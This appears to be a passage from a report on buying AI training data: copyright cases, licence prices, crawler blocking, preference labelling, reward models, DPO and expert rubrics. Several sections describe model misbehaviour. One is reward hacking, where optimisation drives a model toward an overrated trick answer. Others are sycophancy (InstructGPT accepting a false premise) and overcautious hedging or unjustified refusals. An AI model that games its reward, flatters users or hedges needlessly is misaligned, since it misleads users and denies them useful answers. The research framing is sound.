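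Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but was much less sympathetic to developers. The 13 authors had argued that Llama could reproduce passages of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria found that Llama would reproduce no more than 50 words from any of their books, and he rejected the argument about fees. He thought the better argument was market dilution, in which a model trained on novels floods the market with new ones and the originals sell less, but the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that each judge ruled on the record in front of him, so other authors with better evidence could still win.

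The judges disagreed about dilution, but neither counted the loss of a fee for training as market harm. Every fair use deprives an owner of a possible fee, so counting the fee as harm assumes that the owner was entitled to it. Rights holders reply that developers now pay for training text, so copying it for free displaces real sales.

The first appeals court to consider AI training was more receptive to that reply. The start-up ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to frame the questions. In *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*, the law firm Stevens & Lee reports Thomson Reuters's claim that it had already refused ROSS a licence.

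The trial court found that the second and third fair use factors favoured ROSS and the other two favoured Thomson Reuters. In its view, harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025). The Third Circuit affirmed the judgment on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which ROSS had copied to compete directly. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court also found a rapidly developing market for licensing headnotes as training text.

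Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, titled his piece *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. The decision's reach is uncertain, because ROSS's system only returned passages from existing court opinions and the court did not have to decide whether a model that writes new text is transformative. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in California or New York, where most of the big cases are. But its treatment of licensing could hurt a chatbot developer whose competitors already pay for similar text.

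### The case against OpenAI

The next major ruling should come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing a group of cases that includes those brought by The New York Times and the Authors Guild. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked in September for a ruling without a trial, and that Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works instead of reproducing them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields products competing with their own. The US government has sided with the developers, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

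The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a position in between. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation thinks training the models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. If the court agrees, a developer could train on a newspaper without a licence but would still need one to quote today's edition to users.

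US law lets a court award at least $750 for most infringed works, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of actual loss. Rijo puts the number of works that publishers assert at 10.8 million, which comes to $8.1 billion at $750 each. The actual liability could be far lower, since many of the works may not qualify and a court may count a whole newspaper issue as one work.

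*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) described the question as still unsettled on 5 November. Plaintiffs filed eight more AI copyright suits that month, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

### What piracy cost Anthropic

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement received final approval on 20 July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Statutory damages on that many books could range from about $360 million to $72 billion, which helps to explain why Anthropic agreed to pay so much even though it had won on the question of training.

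The $3,000 is compensation for piracy, though it is often treated as a price for training on a book. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, and the settlement gives it no licence for future training. At an assumed $20 per new copy, Anthropic could have bought all 482,000 books for under $10 million and scanned them, which Alsup held to be lawful. That is one trial judge's view, but the case gives developers a practical reason to record where every file came from.

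### Text mining and disclosure in Europe

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For online content, the reservation has to be machine-readable. Research organisations can mine text for scientific research even if the rights holder objects, but a commercial developer's right to use a European website can depend on whether the site carries such a reservation.

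It is less clear how far the exception covers what a model retains. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the exception did not cover this. The ruling was open to appeal.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers placing new general-purpose models on the EU market to adopt a policy for respecting rights holders' reservations and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Under the official template, the summary must cover the main datasets and the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies, but it doesn't list individual works. A novelist could not use it to find out whether a particular book was in the corpus, though a newspaper could learn that a developer had scraped its site. The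 Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What licences cost

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected the reported terms of 24 major data deals made between 2020 and 2025. These are some of the deals for text:

| Seller and buyer | Text | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | News archive and current content | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services |
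| Reddit and Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| The New York Times and Amazon | News, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI | Magazines | At least $16 million a year |
| Wiley and several AI companies | Scientific publications | $23 million |
| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | Journals and textbooks | About $10 million |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title, split equally with the author |

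Buyers often get more than the right to train models on the text. Google's deal with Reddit gives it continuing access to new posts for search as well as training, and Amazon can use Times content for summaries in Alexa. Licences can also include restrictions, such as HarperCollins' limit on how much of a book a model may reproduce word for word.

A dataset buyer faces two problems that don't arise with most goods. First, the buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, but could keep a copy after doing so. A reasonable compromise is for the seller to provide a sample for a small ablation test. Second, nothing in a file proves that the seller holds the rights. An older publishing contract may have no terms covering AI, so it makes sense to ask for a written guarantee that the seller will cover any claims.

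Only 7 of the 24 deals paid the people who created the material, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who say the other 17 rewarded only intermediaries. Both work for Open Data Labs, which builds markets for data and so has an interest in showing that the present market treats creators badly. The 24 deals cover images, music and satellite pictures as well as text, and include two corporate deals and the Bartz settlement, which is one of the seven. The count is also rough, since their table gives a plain "no" for only about nine of the other 17 and marks most of the rest as unclear, partial or not applicable. Still, only two of the text licences clearly pay authors, the HarperCollins deal and one in which *Le Monde* passes on 25% of the revenue to its journalists.

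### Pricing a whole corpus by the book

A 100,000-word book is about 133,000 tokens, so HarperCollins' price of $5,000 per book works out to nearly 4 cents per token. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas estimate the stock of public internet text at around 15 trillion tokens, which would cost about $560 billion at that rate. Renting the computers for Olmo 3 would have cost $2.75 million. The same amount would have licensed 550 books, or about 73 million tokens, compared with the 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

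This is why developers license selectively. They pay for text that they can't lawfully get another way, or that is worth far more to them than an ordinary web page, and rely on exceptions or open licences for most of the corpus. The same reason partly supports the developers' argument that they could not license everything. But rights holders can fairly answer that needing a lot of an expensive input doesn't entitle a business to use it without paying.

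The $560 billion is not a forecast of what a licensing market would charge. Fifteen trillion tokens is the equivalent of 113 million books, which is not far short of the 130 million that Google estimated in 2010 had ever been published. HarperCollins' price applied to selected non-fiction, and nobody would pay it for an average web page. Most licences are also non-exclusive, so an owner can sell the same text repeatedly at almost no extra cost and may accept much less. Google's $60 million a year would buy only 1.6 billion tokens at the book price, and Reddit's users presumably write many times that. (The cost of paying people to write the whole corpus afresh is a different calculation.)

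### When the buyer is also a competitor

Some owners won't sell their text at an ordinary price because the buyer's product may take their readers. In *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025), Taitler, Madmon and colleagues model a publisher that chooses how much of its data to share with an AI platform. The platform can then hire experts to write more. In the model, a user goes to the publisher only if the platform lacks the answer.

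In their example, the whole audience is worth 1 to either side, and a full set of expert data costs the platform 0.32. If the publisher shares nothing, the platform hires the experts, gets every user and earns 0.68. If the publisher shares 68% of its data, the platform gets 68% of the users without hiring anyone. It still earns 0.68, so it has no reason to pay for the data. But the publisher keeps 32% of the users instead of none, and would even pay the platform to take the data.

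In practice, money has mostly gone in the other direction, probably because the model assumes experts can fully replace the publisher's data. Nobody can hire experts to recreate twenty years of Reddit arguments or tomorrow's news. The model also leaves out lawsuits, and developers buy licences partly to protect themselves from being sued. For material that experts can reproduce, such as textbook explanations, publishers probably have less bargaining power than the widely reported deals suggest.

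### Sites that block crawlers

A site's robots.txt file is only a request, which crawlers can ignore. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used web corpus. Within about a year, new robots.txt rules had put off limits roughly 5% of all tokens in C4 and 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of the corpus. These figures are more than two years old, and blocking has since become easier. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for around a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites unless the owner allowed them.

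Cloudflare also began testing payment per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price, and the crawler agrees to pay or leaves without the page. If a page held 1,000 tokens and cost a tenth of a cent, 15 trillion tokens would cost $15 million, a tiny fraction of the cost at the book price. But a developer pays for every page it fetches, including those it later throws away. At this assumed price, the 252.6 billion web documents that Olmo 3's developers started from would have cost about $253 million. Payment for access may not include a licence to train, so the developer still has to read the terms.

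Ignoring a block is becoming riskier. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it had scraped their sites in breach of their terms and bypassed technical protections. Such a claim concerns how the developer obtained the text, so it could succeed even if training itself is fair use.

Blocking reduces the supply of new text more than the supply of old text, because archives such as Common Crawl still hold pages they collected before the blocks began. The 5% figure also understates the effect on quality, since the best-maintained sites were the most likely to block. Developers that crawled early or can afford licences have an advantage over new entrants. Businesses are also keeping their internal documents away from models, and S&P Global's *Are we the data?* (2026) describes developers turning to consumers' chats for further training data.

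## Collecting preference labels and turning them into a reward

A developer can scrape or license existing text, but it has to commission judgments of its new model's answers because none have been published. It writes guidelines, chooses prompts, samples two or more responses to each and pays raters to pick the best one. After checking how often the raters agree, it fits a reward model to their choices and trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Higher scores don't guarantee better answers, so the developer then needs people to judge the trained model's answers.

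### InstructGPT

OpenAI brought this procedure to general-purpose models with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted until the team trained on all the pairs from each ranking together.

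Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They were judging how well each model did what a customer had asked, which GPT-3, as a base model, had not been trained to do. Their preference therefore doesn't show that the smaller model knew more. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size.

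Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing that had gone into pretraining GPT-3, not counting the contractors' time.

### Guidelines and prompts

The guidelines influence what the reward model learns to reward, sometimes in unintended ways. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to value humility about uncertain facts, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

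*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset for which Nvidia asked raters of code to consider comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these code labels scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts and guessing would score 50%. A buyer who mainly wants working code should have raters run the code, or use automatic tests instead of raters.

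Narrower questions make annotators more consistent. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, and the share of responses on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. But such labels contain less information about tone and other minor qualities.

Prompts should resemble the intended use. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers trying out earlier models, with at most 200 per customer, and did not split any customer's prompts between the training and test sets. For Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues capped even popular characters at 3% of the conversations each and ensured that at least 10% of the samples were opening turns.

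### Sampling responses that differ

Raters can't express a preference for a kind of answer they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, using two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival" values) to self-expression. They showed everyday prompts to 15,000 people in five countries. Each prompt came with four responses, three of which the team had written or edited to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

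Sampling repeatedly from one model often leaves out responses that reflect certain values. On average, a set of four sampled responses included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four responses at once that represented "diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Using this prompt with one model worked better than sampling from all 21 models. The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

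The responses should also resemble what the language model will write later in training, since the reward model may be unreliable on anything else. Ouyang and colleagues therefore included some comparisons of responses written by models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

### Choosing raters and what to ask them

OpenAI's earlier work on summaries shows why raters need training. In one experiment, labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were poor. For a later project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the team gave labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Labellers spent thousands of hours producing the training set.

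Liu and colleagues tested how much help raters need. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks and added pairs that people had checked under different conditions.

| What raters had | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | +0.4 |
| Notes on the task and what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| Notes, a strict protocol, search engines and language models | +3.2 |

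Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to search the web but required them to make the final judgment themselves. They banned language models, presumably because raters might copy a model's answer.

Careful judgments are slow. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, reports that 29 full-time annotators each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. A crowd worker may be much faster, but a quick reading is more likely to miss a wrong dose or a bug. For HelpSteer3, the science raters needed a relevant degree and the code raters needed experience as software engineers. That seems sensible, but Wang and colleagues didn't give the same pairs to a general crowd, so their results don't show how much the specialists added. (Having experts write rubrics for difficult tasks is a separate kind of purchase.)

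Most teams ask raters to compare two responses instead of scoring each out of seven. One rater's 5 may be another's 6, but this doesn't matter if both only have to say which response is better. However, a comparison can't show that both responses are bad. HelpSteer3 combines the two approaches by giving raters six choices, from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", plus an option for "neither is valid".

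### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement can mislead because raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa and similar measures correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With two equally likely choices, chance agreement is 50%, so InstructGPT's 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges assessed whether legal answers kept to their sources. They agreed 84.3% of the time, but 86% of the answers were labelled "fully supported", so chance agreement is about 75% and kappa is below 0.4.

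Agreement between people in recent work is mostly similar to InstructGPT's or a little higher. It was close to 80% on 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, and 78% on 23 pairs in *RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents. HelpSteer3's much higher figure, a kappa of 0.89, is not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped pairs on which even those differed widely, and used a version of kappa that penalises small disagreements less.

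People don't always agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they chose the same side 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that slight preferences are often not much more consistent than chance.

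Collecting several labels per pair reduces the noise. Suppose each label matches the majority view with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so 73% agreement implies that *p* is about 84%. The majority label from three raters would match the majority view about 93% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues mostly paid for one label per comparison to save money, while Wang and colleagues collected three to five.

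### Fitting the reward model

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a reward *r* and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If the rewards are equal, A's predicted share of choices is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the predicted share is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 1/1.37, which is 73%. It rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

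The predicted preference between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, so a reward of 4 for an answer to one prompt and 2 for an answer to another doesn't mean that the first answer is better.

To build a reward model, a developer usually takes a fine-tuned language model and replaces its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. Training uses the same kind of error as pretraining, −log *p*, where *p* is now the predicted probability of the rater's choice. The error is 0.31 if the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the other response's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. In the second case, training shifts the two rewards further in the chosen response's favor.

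InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. Contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so there was little room for a higher score.

### Training against the reward without drifting too far

The reward model then serves as the scorer in reinforcement learning. It is only reliable on text like that in its training pairs, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

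reward − β × log(probability now / probability at the start).

If the model becomes ten times as likely to write a response, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23, so the change is worthwhile only if the response's reward is at least 0.23 higher than that of the alternatives. The average of the logarithm over the model's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of drift.

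For a given β, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the choice of β matters with an example in which a model can write a good answer, a mediocre one or a rare trick answer. Their starting probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives them 0.60, 0.40 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common answers correctly but overrates the trick answer.

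| Penalty β | Good, mediocre, trick | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 84%, 11%, 5% | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 90%, 2%, 8% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 77%, 0%, 23% | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 31%, 0%, 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The average reward rises with each row of the table, but with the weakest penalty the answers are worse than before training. Labelling more ordinary pairs might not reveal this problem, because the trick answer rarely appears in them.

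### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

*r* = β × log(probability now / probability at the start) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can therefore use the language model's own probabilities in place of the rewards and train the model directly on the raters' choices. At β = 0.1, predicting a 73% preference for A requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to grow by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. If A has 200 tokens and B's probability stays the same, each of A's tokens needs to become only about 5% more likely on average.

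DPO is simpler and takes less computing because the model doesn't have to write new responses during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat the usual reinforcement learning method. Wang and colleagues chose a different reinforcement learning method for HelpSteer3 because it had clearly beaten DPO in their earlier work. DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it gets no feedback on the new kinds of responses the model starts to produce during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that with DPO and similar methods, the quality of answers also rises and then falls as the model drifts from its starting point.

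### How many labels it takes

Human labels are too expensive for large experiments, so researchers often use a big reward model as a simulated rater. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

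Returns diminish quickly after that. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. On that curve, going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons adds slightly less than going from 600 to 6,000, though it takes ten times as many new labels. A plain logarithm fits nearly as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. The gain may also come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of labels, because the team always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest a thousand. With real raters, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

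The quality of preference pairs can matter more than their number. Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to their training data and got no improvement over their initial reward model. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 pairs from an early version of their checked data beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

A few tens of thousands of good labels can also change the finished model a great deal. HelpSteer3 has 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 raters. Training Llama 3.3 against a reward model built on its English part raised the score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. A language model judges that test, so some of the gain may come from longer or more heavily formatted answers. Nie and colleagues also had annotators try to get Meta's characters to break their instructions, then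 rewrite the responses that did. Violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the whole project, although the team changed much else in that time.

### Using a model as the judge

A language model can replace some or all of the human raters. In constitutional AI, a well-known version that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles and a model uses them to label which of two responses is less harmful. The principles are easy to read and change, but how the model applies one such as "choose the less harmful response" still depends on its earlier training.

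AI judges do well on simple agreement. In *TaP*, they agreed with people up to 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% between people. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other because individual errors partly cancel out in a majority. If two people agree 80% of the time, a judge that always picked the majority's answer would agree with each person about 89% of the time. In *RideWay*, a panel of AI judges matched blind human checks on 68 of 75 agent runs, but the panel was judging whether a task had succeeded, which is easier than judging a matter of taste.

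The AI judges in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. This could mean they are accurate or share the same biases. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. OpenAI's terms may also restrict commercial use of labels made with its models.

Liu and colleagues ran a more direct comparison by training reward models on the selected pairs. Pairs selected by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1, which could be noise, while pairs selected by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had labelled improved their result by 0.9. These language models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger, so the gap may have narrowed. The mixed approach still looks sensible, with people labelling a few thousand varied pairs, a model labelling the rest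 using those as examples, and people checking a random sample of the model's labels.

### Whose preferences count

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a particular group. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions, and the prompts came from early customers. Han and colleagues argue for learning from users' reactions because trained annotators may not want what ordinary users want.

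Adding raters from more places helps only if the reward can represent their differences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a secular reply to a message about a bereavement and 40% prefer a religious one. Bradley-Terry turns this into a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of the secular reply. It would produce the same gap if every rater only slightly preferred the secular reply. In the first case, if a model always gives the secular reply, four in ten users get the one they like less. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly criticises single scores for hiding how uncertain people's preferences are.

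Routine cleaning makes real disagreement between annotators harder to notice. HelpSteer3 dropped pairs with large disagreements, partly because it considered them too subjective, and *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree. Dropping such samples is reasonable if the annotators were careless, but it also removes the questions on which people really differ.

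A developer can keep every individual label and check whether disagreement correlates with the labellers' country, age or religion. Community Alignment allows this for more than 2,500 sets of responses, each judged by at least ten people. *PLURAL* (2026) organises its data by country, with about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. The developer can then train versions for different groups or have the model ask what kind of answer the user wants, though somebody still has to decide which differences to accommodate.

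### Bias towards length and agreement

Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so raters often choose them, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested this with pairs in which a labeller had improved a summary by making it shorter. People preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Controlling for length also reduced the finished model's lead over human-written summaries by about 5 points.

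Wang and colleagues found a larger effect in their English reward model. The model ranked a short correct answer above a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the incorrect answer was long. For a reward model trained on their multilingual labels, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Any developer can run this test before training against a reward model. Nie and colleagues also filter out pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model can't rely on either. For DPO, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length did not stop quality from falling and may have made the decline worse.

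Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, can arise in much the same way. A rater who shares the user's mistake, or doesn't check, may well choose the answer that goes along with it. InstructGPT, asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues blame a shortage of prompts with false premises in the training data, so adding some is an obvious remedy. Another is to require fact-checking, as Liu and colleagues did. A simple test is to ask the same factual question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and see whether the answer changes. (Flattery became a public problem in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o.)

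### When the reward rises and human judgments fall

The pattern in the table of penalties above also occurs with real raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes an experiment in which labellers compared human-written summaries with those from models trained with weaker and weaker drift penalties. As the penalty weakened, the models' summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the predicted preference stayed high, so that eventually a higher reward went with a lower human rating.

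Gao and colleagues measured the curve with a simulated rater. When they sampled many responses and kept the one with the highest reward, the true gain followed *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to zero when the drift is twice as large, at *d* = *a*/*b*. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. A drift penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, although this result may depend on their settings.

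According to Aouad and colleagues, the permitted KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more units.

Some signs are visible in the answers themselves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetition, wordiness and exaggerated style. Nie and colleagues have annotators flag unjustified refusals and stock phrases that recur across conversations. The researchers also train with one reward model and compare the finished models using both it and a second one, which can catch answers that only the first scores too highly. But both reward models were trained on the same labels, so they may share a bias.

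For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the final system against human judgments kept out of training. It is better to test at several points during training, using new prompts and raters who didn't label the training data. About 400 comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within 5 percentage points. If the reward keeps rising while the win rate falls by more than 5 points, the developer should go back to the earlier version and collect new labels on the responses that the reward model overrated.

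## Commissioning expert work and graded tasks

A preference label compares two particular answers. Once training changes the kind of answers a model writes, the developer has to buy new labels or rely on a reward model fitted to the old ones. A good checker can score any number of new attempts at the same task. This is one reason developers now spend heavily on rubrics and graded task environments, in which a model works in a simulated workplace or computer and a checker scores the result.

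The other reason is that training on ratings had made chatbots sound clever without making them reliable enough for professional work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the people who produce training data, describes software as the exception, because developers can test code automatically. They can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement that way, so they have paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria for good work. An ordinary annotator can't easily replace these professionals, because someone who has never audited a company might pick the better-written of two audits and miss the error in it.

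Developers still buy demonstrations from experts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter by the research group Epoch AI, and found that demonstrations are more practical when a good example is easy to produce but a reliable checker is hard to build.

### Training on results a computer can check

Suppose a model makes four attempts to enter a batch of invoices, and only one passes a program's check of the totals. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. A common form of reinforcement learning subtracts this average from each score, giving +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure, and then makes the successful attempt more likely. If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

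Tasks therefore need the right difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% pass rate has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but only a 15% chance in eight. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

Automatic checking saves a great deal of human grading. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. The checker scores 320 attempts over that time. If an expert needed half an hour for each, grading them by hand would take 160 hours. (Mechanize sells tasks and uses the estimate to argue against buying cheap ones. A developer running its own model may also pay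 less than $15.)

People still have to choose the task, decide what counts as success and make sure the checker measures it. A program also can't measure every aspect of quality. For example, two pieces of code may pass the same tests even though one is much easier to maintain.

Rubrics extend this kind of training to work that a simple program can't grade. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model grades each attempt against a checklist written for that task, and the grade becomes the reward. Rubrics can also help when a task has a right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, cites work in which rubrics penalised bad mathematical reasoning that checking only the final answer would have missed.

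### How experts make one task

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in unusual detail. It presents a set of 160 accounting tasks that Mercor, a large supplier of training data, built with the finance software company Ramp. These tasks are for testing models, but training tasks take the same form.

The team first invented ten companies, each as it stood at the end of a month, and specified every file and every deliberate contradiction between files. Software generated most of the files, and experts reviewed them. The 42 experts had a median of 11 years' experience. For each task, they wrote a request like one an accountant would get at work, a model answer and a rubric averaging 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria. Each criterion covers one fact or judgment, can be understood on its own and requires nothing beyond the request. As part of quality control, someone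 independently solved the task again. The team then ran three AI models on the tasks and kept the companies whose tasks were hard for the models.

In one of the published practice tasks, a law firm pays some costs on behalf of clients and expects to recover them, so it should record these costs as an asset (account 1300) rather than an expense (account 5000). The task is to reconcile the firm's ledger of these advances with its main accounts and find any costs in the wrong category. The main planted error is $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers on the Whitfield case, which the firm had recorded as an expense.

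| Criterion | Result for Muse-Spark-1.1 |
|---|---|
| Identifies the Whitfield contract lawyers' fees as costs to record as an asset | Not met |
| States that these fees total $23,500.00 | Not met |
| 22 other criteria | 11 met |

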